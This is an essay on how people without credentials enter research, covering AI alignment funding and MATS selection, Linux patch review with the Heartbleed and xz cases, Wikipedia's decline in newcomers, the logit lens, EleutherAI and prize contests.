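Many of his contemporaries lacked this freedom. Hooke worked for a salary, and Galileo, as Mastroianni points out, spent much of his career trying to please patrons. An independent alignment researcher is in much the same position as Galileo. Patronage can leave a researcher fairly free if there are many patrons with different tastes, since someone who offends one can try another. Researchers have less freedom when there are only a few patrons who know each other.

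Wentworth's guide describes such a life in 2021. He was 29, chose his own research and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He had left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually heard back within a month. He had never been to graduate school, but he thought his undergraduate courses had covered much the same material as a PhD programme.

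Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best source of money for this work. Based on a conversation with one of its managers, he listed three ways to get a grant: write an unusually clear application, have a reference from someone the managers trusted, or have already published something online that showed an understanding of the problem. He expected most newcomers to use the third, and his main example was posts and comments on LessWrong. The forum didn't ask its contributors for credentials, but their writing there could serve as a credential when they applied for funding.

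According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $5–6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million, and the fund closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, including grants to individuals. A smaller successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has replaced it.

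Wentworth's funding also became less secure. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant it had recommended for him, saying it had learned of public statements he had made that were "contrary to the values of SFF". He kept an earlier grant that the fund had already paid. The fund gave no scientific reason for its decision, though a funder may have good reasons not to support someone whose statements it objects to, and most universities also have rules about conduct. Boyle never had to worry about losing his income this way.

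### Where the money is now

Over the same period, total funding grew sharply. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. It gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution. At its peak rate of giving, the Long-Term Future Fund would have needed nearly thirty years to give away as much.

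Coefficient Giving has also become faster at approving grants. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member investigating it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it agreed to give $10 million towards an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety. This is a great improvement for anyone who has waited a year to hear from a government agency, but it also means that two people can decide whether a large project happens.

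Unknown applicants can apply directly for only a small part of this money. The thirteen funders in Manifund's main table expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving. The six that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8 per cent. These figures are rough because many are estimates and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for particular kinds of work, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, has no application process for AI safety grants.

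The funders also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. In July 2026, LessWrong's Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. An author whom LessWrong's leading members admire may therefore find it easier to get funding as well as readers.

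There are some signs of wider access to funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) named Jaan Tallinn as the only funder, with twelve advisers, and Moskovitz joined him the following year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, across all its causes. Beginners can now apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. Its short application form takes about fifteen minutes, and it usually replies within days. But BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, so these small grants don't give researchers a fully independent alternative.

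### Getting into MATS

Many newcomers now enter the field through a training programme. MATS (2026) offers its fellows $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, along with housing, meals, computing power and a mentor, and says it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook". Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Summer 2026*. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving".

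For that summer, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, a success rate of 5.7 per cent. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored these applications against a set of criteria, which cut them to 804. Finally, mentors reviewed the people who had applied to them and ranked 189.

The scoring for experimental research shows how a selection process can put outsiders at a disadvantage even when it doesn't require a degree. Research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research part by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone from a distant field with perfect marks would therefore score 80 out of 100, the same as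 an applicant with relevant experience who got 60 per cent for research and full marks for the rest. This may be a fair way to predict who will do well in a twelve-week programme, but it works against the kind of person Wentworth hoped to attract, who brings ideas from a subject that nobody else in the field knows.

MATS admits people without doctorates. It reports that 10 per cent of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 programme had one and 48 per cent were still studying for a degree. But only about 2 per cent of applicants in four rounds before summer 2026 had not been to college, and the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent over those rounds, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026). MATS also advises applicants to get to know the alignment community and find "credible references". References from AI safety organisations were more strongly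 associated with selection than any other kind.

MATS has examined its own methods more candidly than most universities do. In three rounds, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. The mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had good scores, so the test might still have been useful for ruling out weak applicants. But all the information in the applications together explained only 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds, so MATS must be turning away many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

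MATS also selects its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80. It used experts' opinions of different research directions to decide which researchers would get fellows. A direction that the experts thought unpromising would get fewer newcomers, no matter how many wanted to work on it.

### Whether money has become the gate

Funding controls less in these communities than credentials do in a university. A rejected applicant may change a funder's mind with a good enough post on LessWrong. MATS encourages unsuccessful applicants to reapply and doesn't hold earlier attempts against them. There are also far more paid places in alignment than in 2010, when people who didn't get a grant usually had no job in the field.

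Money largely determines who can work full time and who can run expensive experiments. Funders and training programmes also can't examine every stranger closely, so they look for signs of competence, much as universities do when they hire. Some of these signs are new, such as a well-regarded forum post or a reference from an alignment organisation. A MATS fellowship is probably now another, since three-quarters of those who attended before 2026 now work in the field. These newer signs are easier to get than a doctorate, but their value depends on the opinion of a fairly small group of people, many of whom know each other.

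A well-paid programmer who studies alignment in the evenings may be the person whose finances most resemble Boyle's. They can choose an unfashionable question and offend any funder in the field without losing their income. But Boyle had his days free and several assistants.

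## Open contribution and restricted approval in open-source software and Wikipedia

Open-source software and Wikipedia both depend on contributions from strangers, and both are older than LessWrong. In an open-source project, developers publish their code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. One of the largest is Linux, which Linus Torvalds started in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. Its kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, runs on most web servers and every Android phone. About 2,000 developers work on the kernel each year, according to *How the development process works* in the Linux kernel documentation. Nobody needs a degree or a programming job to join them.

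### How a change gets into Linux

Suppose a student's laptop loses its wifi connection whenever it wakes from sleep. She finds the mistake in the driver, the part of the Linux kernel that runs the wifi card, and writes a patch, a short file listing the lines to remove and add. She emails it to a public mailing list for wireless networking and explains the problem. She doesn't have to apply first. The kernel's guide for contributors, *Working with the kernel development community*, opens with a welcome to anyone who wants to become a kernel developer.

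Other developers on the list reply with criticisms. Few patches are good enough when first posted, according to the kernel's advice on *Followthrough*, so she will probably have to send a second or third version. Software also tests patches. Intel's kernel test robot, for example, takes patches from the mailing lists, compiles them for many kinds of processor and emails the author if something breaks.

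A contributor to the Linux kernel needs a maintainer to accept her patch. Most parts of the kernel have one, and a public file lists their names. Maintainers usually have other jobs, and some now also have to deal with patches written by AI, so she may hear nothing for a while. The kernel documentation advises contributors who get no reply to keep updating the patch and resending it. If the maintainer accepts the patch, it goes into the maintainer's own copy of the kernel and then into a combined copy called linux-next, where testers look for conflicts with other people's changes.

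Every two or three months, Torvalds spends about two weeks merging the changes that maintainers have collected. Developers then spend six to ten weeks fixing problems before he releases the new version, which typically contains about 13,000 changes. A small fix like the student's can be accepted quickly, but a large or controversial change can take years, and some are never accepted. Kleen (2008), in *On submitting kernel patches*, warned that getting innovative features through review could be "a rough ride". He worked at Intel, so professionals evidently found review difficult too.

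Torvalds is the only person who can merge changes into the official kernel, but he can't read them all. For one release in 2011, he personally chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches. He generally trusts the maintainers who report to him, and they trust the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this a "chain of trust", and it rarely has more than two or three links.

People usually become maintainers through their past work. They send good patches, fix the problems those patches cause and review other people's patches, until an existing maintainer asks for their help. Anyone can check this record, because the project's software stores the author of every change and the mailing lists keep the arguments. Newcomers can start a record by fixing known bugs, but not by submitting spelling corrections, which experienced developers find annoying. A good record can also lead to a job, since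 companies often hire well-known kernel developers.

A patch to the Linux kernel needs a maintainer's support, much as a paper at the early Royal Society needed a fellow's, but the contributor doesn't have to know the maintainer or be introduced. If every maintainer refuses her patch, she can still legally copy the kernel and distribute her own version. She would then have to keep it up to date with thousands of changes by other people, which is realistic for a company or a large group but not for most individuals.

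### Whether enough readers find every mistake

Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) is the best-known argument for open development. Raymond, a programmer, had been surprised that Linux worked because he believed that a small group had to build an operating system carefully and release it only when it was ready. Linus Torvalds instead released new versions of Linux sometimes more than once a day and let his users find the faults. In a chapter called *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

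The person who finds a problem doesn't have to be the one who fixes it. Raymond first wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody", but Torvalds replied that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. More users help because each uses the program a little differently, and so is likely to run into different faults. Users who test a program also don't need to coordinate much, so a project can add a thousand testers more easily than a thousand designers.

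Raymond's main evidence was Linux's reliability. He argued that if he were wrong, a system that complex, with so many people working on it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This doesn't follow, because Torvalds was also choosing which changes to accept, and that may have prevented a collapse. A program can also run for years with a serious flaw that ordinary use never triggers.

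OpenSSL, an open-source library that websites use to encrypt their traffic, had such a flaw. At the end of 2011 its developers accepted a new feature from Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, after one of them reviewed it. The feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and getting the same message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a message of a few bytes, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive the message plus almost 64,000 bytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or encryption keys.

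The flaw, later named Heartbleed, was in released versions for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it. When they disclosed it in April 2014, it affected roughly half a million secure websites. Anyone could have read the code, and the mistake was simple enough that a competent programmer looking at the right lines might have seen it at once. But OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Many of the companies that depended on it apparently assumed that somebody else was checking the code.

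Heartbleed fits Torvalds's version of the claim better than Raymond's, because the flaw was easy to fix but took two years to find. Millions of people used OpenSSL every day without noticing the flaw, because it didn't crash anything or slow anything down. Raymond's defenders can reply that OpenSSL didn't have enough eyeballs, but unless they can say in advance how many are enough, they can explain away any bug that people find late.

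The xz backdoor was a deliberate attack. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a set of tools for compressing files, more or less alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The following spring, other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes directly, and soon afterwards was publishing new versions.

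In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the downloadable package but not in the public code repository that reviewers normally read. Jia Tan had also persuaded the managers of an automated testing service to switch off a feature that might have exposed the backdoor.

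Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on database software, found the xz backdoor in late March. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to xz. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

Raymond could reasonably claim this as a success. Freund was using the software in an unusual way, noticed something odd, and could investigate because the code was open. But he might never have looked if the attacker hadn't made the mistake of leaving the backdoor slow. Publishing the code did little good because the dangerous part wasn't where people would read it.

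The attack also exposed a weakness in judging people by their record. Much of Jia Tan's earlier work was useful, so it was reasonable for Collin to be impressed. The work showed that Jia Tan could program well, but it wasn't good evidence of Jia Tan's intentions. The Royal Society's fellows thought a gentleman would tell the truth partly because he had a reputation to lose. A person using a false name loses very little when others discover the lie, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

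### Nupedia and Wikipedia

Jimmy Wales, an internet entrepreneur, launched a free encyclopedia called Nupedia in March 2000 and hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to run it. Anyone could propose an article, but editors and reviewers had to be experts, and most had doctorates. An article went through seven stages:

1. An editor assigned the topic to an author.
2. The editor found a lead reviewer.
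3. The lead reviewer assessed the draft.
4. Other people reviewed it openly.
5. Lead copyeditors corrected it.
6. Other volunteers suggested further corrections.
7. The editors gave final approval and prepared it for publication.

Nupedia approved its first article, on atonal music, in June or July 2000, according to Sanger's *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*. A year later it had just over 20 articles. It had covered 24 topics when its server crashed for good in September 2003.

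Sanger proposed a simpler site where anyone could write or edit an article without approval, and Wikipedia opened on 15 January 2001. By his count it had about 600 articles by the end of that month, 1,300 in March and 3,900 in May. His January figure may be too high, since another account gives 200 after the first month, but both are far more than Nupedia ever published. Wikipedia had about 18,000 articles after a year. The English edition alone now has more than 7.2 million.

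Sanger argues that Nupedia failed partly because it was neglected, so these numbers don't show that experts can't produce an encyclopedia. He had to run both Nupedia and Wikipedia until Wales's company, which was losing money after the dot-com crash, stopped paying him. By then, Nupedia's experts had agreed to a two-stage process much like a journal's, and he believes it would have produced thousands of articles "very quickly". He also notes that many of the people who got Wikipedia started came from Nupedia, which had about 2,000 people on its mailing list.

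Sanger was defending a system he had helped design, but he is probably right that seven stages were unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which publishes refereed articles by experts, started in 1995 and had 1,774 entries by August 2022, or about 65 a year. Scholarpedia, a refereed encyclopedia that runs on wiki software, reached 1,816 articles in its first seventeen years. Both have done much better than Nupedia, but neither is evidence that experts would have written thousands of articles quickly. Expert review can work for an encyclopedia if its readers are willing to wait and don't need it to cover everything.

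Wikipedia's openness worked because bad edits were easy to remove. The site keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can undo a change, or "revert" it, in seconds. Volunteers filter edits after publication, and for the first few years they could keep up.

### How Wikipedia's defences affected newcomers

The number of people making at least five edits a month to the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues asked whether the site was attracting worse newcomers or driving away good ones.

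The researchers took a random sample of 100 new Wikipedia editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five raters, two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers, reviewed each person's first editing session without seeing the date. They sorted the newcomers into four categories: vandals, people damaging articles for fun, people trying to help without success, and people making valuable contributions. The raters often disagreed about these categories, so the researchers combined the last two as "desirable" newcomers and the first two as undesirable ones. With only two categories, 93.6 per cent of individual ratings agreed with the group.

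The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2 per cent in early 2005 to 79.8 per cent in early 2006, but then stayed fairly steady. Their treatment changed much more over the following year:

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing two to six months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

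Newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay. Halfaker and colleagues found that a revert cut a desirable newcomer's odds of staying by about 40 per cent, after adjusting for factors including how many edits people had made and when they joined. The raters had the impression that most of these newcomers had misunderstood Wikipedia's customs. An experienced editor could often have rewritten their contribution instead of removing it.

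Editors were also using new software to fight vandalism. One program, Huggle, showed them a queue of suspicious edits and let them reject each one with a single click. When newcomers asked about a revert on an article's discussion page, editors who had used Huggle replied 7 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in 2010 for editors who had reverted by hand. The researchers also counted 918 newcomers who tried to discuss a revert with a bot and so had even less chance of an answer.

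The software had benefits. By 2012 one bot was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, usually within seconds, work that volunteers could not easily have done themselves. The evidence that the software did extra harm to good newcomers is weak, because the estimated effect was large but so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

Reverts probably explain only a small part of the decline. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who stayed fell by about 14 percentage points, while the share with a reverted edit rose by about 12 points. Only about a quarter of those additional reverted newcomers would have stayed without the revert, so even if all of them left because of it, reverts would account for about 3 of the 14 points. With the 40 per cent reduction in the odds of staying, they would account for about 1. The other causes may still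 include forms of gatekeeping, such as deleting newcomers' articles, sending them warnings, or rejecting their later edits.

Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's rules had become harder to change. Editors proposed 217 new policies in 2005 and adopted 27. In 2011 they proposed only 16. Editors were also more likely to reject changes to existing rules when they came from newer editors than from long-standing ones. A mature project needs fewer new rules, but the difficulty of changing existing ones meant that newcomers had to follow rules they had little say in.

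### What later studies found

In 2018 TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis on hundreds of other wikis, many of them about films or games, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. The average wiki also grew for several years and then declined, and newcomers whose edits were rejected were again less likely to stay. Because these wikis had started at different times, an outside event such as the rise of Facebook is unlikely to have caused the pattern, as the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) explains.

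The researchers didn't have raters separate good newcomers from vandals, partly because many of the wikis were in languages they couldn't read. They also couldn't test the effect of bots, which were very rare on these sites. But the sites declined anyway, so bots can't be necessary for a decline.

Stronger evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020), which compared contributions to 136 wikis before and after they suddenly started requiring people to create an account before editing. The requirement reduced bad contributions, but it reduced good ones by much more. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, apparently because they had been responding to edits by people without accounts, including poor edits that needed fixing.

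A filter that blocks most bad contributions can also deter many good ones. In Joseph (2025), *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, Benjamin Mako Hill describes a fan site whose manager was proud of its new restrictions. They had stopped more than 70 per cent of bad contributions but had also cut good ones by 20 to 40 per cent. If such a site had been getting 100 bad edits and 500 good ones a week, the restrictions would have stopped more than 70 bad edits and lost between 100 and 200 good ones. Nobody there had noticed the loss, because moderators see the vandalism they block but not the people who give up. Hill began this research opposed to almost any restriction and now accepts that sites need some.

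Wikipedia has also tried to retain newcomers, with mixed results. On the German Wikipedia, a symbolic award raised the share of newcomers active the next month from 35 to 42 per cent. A much larger experiment tested a homepage with suggested tasks on 27 Wikipedias. The homepage led slightly more people to make a first edit but had no effect on how many stayed (Warncke-Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*).

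The English Wikipedia now assigns each new account a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) used the first questions of 34,073 people to compare similar newcomers who did and didn't get a reply. In the two weeks after a reply, 22 per cent edited an article, compared with an estimated 20 per cent without a reply. The difference was about half as large when the researchers measured both groups from the same moment. Replies helped more with questions about Wikipedia's rules, but had no detectable effect on people who didn't know what to work on.

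A friendly reply takes little effort and seems to help slightly, especially when someone has run into an unfamiliar rule, but it won't reverse a decline in participation by itself. LessWrong's moderators usually tell new users why they rejected a first post. This is probably useful, but an explanation may not make up for the rejection.

### What a research forum can copy

LessWrong has something like Linux's arrangement, since anyone can submit work and people gain influence through a public record. But a programmer's record consists largely of code that other people have run, often for years. If a patch breaks someone's wifi, that person will complain, and the maintainer can see who wrote it. Karma mostly records that readers liked a post soon after it appeared, and the post may still be wrong.

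Tests filter out many bad patches before anyone has to argue about them. They also let an unknown author win an argument with a famous one, by showing that the famous author's code crashes and their own doesn't. But code can appear to work and still have a serious flaw, as OpenSSL did with the Heartbleed bug, and maintainers can't use a test to decide whether a new feature is worth having.

Wikipedia's editors can ask for a reliable published source instead of working out for themselves whether a claim is true, so a careful amateur can check a professor's paragraph. This depends on researchers, editors and referees elsewhere having already examined the claim, so Wikipedia doesn't accept original research. It took this rule from Nupedia, where Sanger recalls that enforcing it led the classics editor to leave. A research forum can't adopt the rule, because most of what it exists to publish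 is original research.

Readers can't test an original argument in either of these ways. Suppose someone posts an argument that any sufficiently capable AI system will try to avoid being switched off. Readers can't run it like code, and if a reliable source had already established the conclusion, there would be less reason to write the post. Readers have to follow each step and look for a case the author missed, which may take an expert several hours. Some posts contain parts that others can test, such as an experiment with public code or a prediction with a date. For these parts, a forum could follow Linux and expect authors to supply what readers need to test them.

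A forum can also be more lenient with newcomers than Linux or Wikipedia, because readers can ignore a bad post, while a bad patch can affect everyone who uses the kernel. But readers who can ignore a post also have less reason to look for its mistakes. When part of the kernel breaks, a named maintainer is usually responsible for dealing with it, whereas nobody on LessWrong has to correct a ten-year-old post that people still cite.

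## What people without credentials have contributed, and when to expect it

Readers can test a forum post if its author publishes the code behind it. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, along with a notebook of code that anyone could run in a browser. The post introduced the logit lens, which shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Professional researchers have since used and improved the method.

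### The logit lens

GPT-2, the model in the post, predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its largest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token it reads into a list of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers change in turn. The model then multiplies the final list by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

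Nostalgebraist applied this final step to the lists from earlier layers, multiplying the table by each list to get scores, so the method needs no extra training. The earliest layers often produced nonsense, but the middle ones produced sensible guesses that later layers refined. In one example, the text ended with "model with 175" and the actual next word was "billion". The model's early guess was "million", but its final prediction was a comma.

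This could easily have failed, because each layer might have rearranged the numbers in its own way, and the table would then have turned them into gibberish. Nostalgebraist thought it worked because a layer adds a change to the list it receives instead of writing a new one, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning. Nostalgebraist also claimed in the post that the model discards its input almost at once. A reader pointed out that the plots showed only part of what was happening, and nostalgebraist added new ones in which the jump after the first layer was far smaller.

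The logit lens also proved less general than it looked. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's "tuned lens" trains a small translator for each layer, because different layers can represent the same thing differently. Nostalgebraist helped develop the first version of the tuned lens.

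Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the logit lens in one of its course chapters. The chapter calls the LessWrong post that introduced the technique the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model. This is too generous, since the post mentions earlier work on other parts of these models. But dozens of later LessWrong posts link to it, some as recent as July 2026, so people evidently still find it useful.

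It is harder to say whether this was amateur work, because the post doesn't give its author's name, degree or employer, and mentions only "my work with GPT-2". It is therefore poor evidence of what someone without training can do, though it better supports the idea that readers don't need an author's credentials when they can run the code themselves.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model much larger than its earlier ones, but had not released it, and the group wanted to build a version that anyone could study. One founder, Connor Leahy, had access to many of Google's AI chips through a research programme. In its light-hearted first retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) says that the founders didn't expect to get very far and had little else to do during the pandemic.

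Around the start of 2021, EleutherAI published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It released several models that year, and in February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest English language model the public could download at the time. It also wrote software for testing models, which many other groups now use.

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Those who gave their occupations in the first retrospective included a doctoral student at New York University, a mathematician, an undergraduate, a machine-learning engineer and two web developers. Most were amateurs in that nobody paid them for this work, but many had relevant training. The others could help because building a language model involves a lot of ordinary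 programming. One of the web developers spent a month collecting and cleaning data, and the other was welcome because machine-learning engineers need JavaScript but dislike writing it.

Phang and colleagues also report that people with little background in computer science sometimes became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they had reason to think well of their own group. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that volunteers often lost interest or delivered work late. Because the group did its research in public, other people could also publish its ideas without giving credit.

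The volunteers depended on companies for hardware. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided chips in return for public thanks and an open release of the model. When a worldwide shortage delayed the chips, the volunteers could do little but wait.

They found it even harder to keep people. Activity fell so much in the spring and summer of 2022 that members wondered whether the group was finished. Its leaders had left for OpenAI, other companies or their own organisations. EleutherAI blames this partly on teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy had also found that volunteers wouldn't do boring work.

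In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, after concluding that most contributors couldn't keep up research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, it said, over twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Anyone can still join the server, but EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe".

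Beginners now have a separate route into research. EleutherAI's summer programme in 2025 drew more than 500 applications and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. By May 2026 it had led to at least four workshop papers, which EleutherAI reports were the first publications for most of the participants involved. This is a good result for a programme with no budget, but EleutherAI turned away most applicants, even though it grew out of an open chat server.

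### Outsiders in prize contests

People remember the logit lens and EleutherAI because they succeeded. InnoCentive, a company that came out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001, has records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Firms post scientific problems there, usually ones their own laboratories have failed to solve, and offer a prize. Anyone can send in a solution, and the firm judges it without knowing who wrote it.

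*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 of these problems from 26 firms. On average, 241 people opened each problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms awarded prizes for 49 problems, or about 30 per cent. This is impressive if the firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them.

The researchers then surveyed the 993 people who had submitted something and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked each person to rate a problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked, familiarity with similar problems and who chose to enter, they found that people further from the problem's field were more likely to win.

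The paper reports a 3.3 per cent increase in the odds of winning for each step on the scale. About 12 per cent of the people surveyed had won, so moving from 1 to 7 would raise a 12 per cent chance to about 14 per cent. The paper's statistical model suggests that the intended figure may be 3.3 percentage points of probability, which would be a much larger effect.

The evidence is weak in either case. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. Without the adjustments, the correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The result also weakened when the researchers left out the 36 people who had worked in teams.

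The researchers found a stronger effect for women, whom they treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment. Women who entered were considerably more likely to win than men who entered. But only seven of the winners in the survey were women, and the researchers acknowledge that women may have entered only when they were very confident.

Sixty-five per cent of the entrants had a PhD, and another 19 per cent had some other advanced degree. On average, they rated their distance from the problem at 2.9 on a scale where 4 meant the boundary of their field, so the average entrant was still working inside it. Winners succeeded largely because they knew something useful that the firm's specialists didn't. One winner, a scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography, solved a toxicology problem with methods common in crystallography. Nearly three-quarters of winners had built at least partly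 on solutions that they or others had already developed.

This is compatible with the view that expertise usually transfers badly. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) argues that experts often can't carry their skill even into fields that seem similar to their own. A contest can still work, because hundreds of people look at a problem, most of them decide they can't help, and the firm needs only one good answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect distance to stop helping beyond some point, but their data wouldn't show this, since people who felt too far from a problem probably never entered.

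### Questions that professionals neglect

Firms chose the questions in these contests, but an amateur can also choose a question that professionals leave alone. *Amateur hour* (Krpan, 2021) makes this case for psychology, defining an amateur as anyone who isn't a professional psychology researcher. Krpan wrote it with a co-author who listed a Substack newsletter as an institution.

They identify six areas that academic psychologists neglect: long-term projects, observation, speculation, work across disciplines, taboo or uncommon subjects, and "aimless" projects with no planned outcome. The co-author gives some of the reasons in an essay, *What are we blind to?*. Newly hired science faculty have more publications than they used to, so a young researcher who spends ten years on one theory may not have a job at the end. An amateur's salary doesn't depend on publishing. Amateurs may also belong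 to an unusual subculture, or have access to unusual data, that no professional has studied.

The paper's best-known example of an amateur is Scott Alexander, who writes about psychology on his blog. But he is also a practising psychiatrist, and the paper describes him as highly expert and close to the field. When the co-author presented the paper in *lesswrong discussed in new ideas in psychology article*, one reader objected in the comments that "amateur" suggests someone both unpaid and unskilled, and proposed "unsubsidized" instead, which would describe Alexander better.

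A question that academics neglect because of their incentives isn't necessarily worth studying. Some questions are unpopular because several people tried them and got nowhere. A wider range of approaches doesn't reliably produce better research either. *The Diversity Gap*, a paper on when diversity improves science, reports that studies in psychology and behavioural science sometimes find a benefit but often find no effect or a negative one.

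The co-author also admits in the essay that it is hard to keep working on something for years when the payoff is uncertain and encouragement is rare. EleutherAI's volunteers worked together and had some famous results, yet many drifted away within two years. Amateurs are free to spend ten years on a project, but probably few will.

### When no expert gains from being right

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) makes a more general argument about when an outsider can expect to do better than experts. It begins with the stock market. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. An amateur who thinks they have found an obviously cheap share is therefore probably wrong, because professionals would already have bought it.

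Many institutions don't correct themselves like this. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, lists three kinds of reason. The people who make a decision may not benefit from making it well. Someone who knows better may be unable to prove it to the people who need to know. Or many people might have to change their behavior simultaneously, so nobody gains by changing first.

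Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. Prices in Japan had been flat or falling for years, and some economists thought the Bank should create much more money. Yudkowsky, who isn't an economist, agreed and believed the Bank's caution was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth.

He thought such a large mistake could last because the people involved had little incentive to correct it. The Bank's officials would receive almost none of the benefit if they changed the policy and it worked, but everyone would blame them if it failed. An economist outside the Bank who knew the right policy couldn't profit from correcting the mistake the way a trader can profit from buying an underpriced share. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts this reasoning in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and adds that even insiders who knew a blogger was right about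 the Bank would have found it difficult to act.

These incentives explain how a mistake could persist, but they don't show that the Bank was making one. For the economics, Yudkowsky relied on people such as Scott Sumner, a professional economist with a blog. Yudkowsky still had to choose well between experts who disagreed, but that is easier than being right when all of them are wrong.

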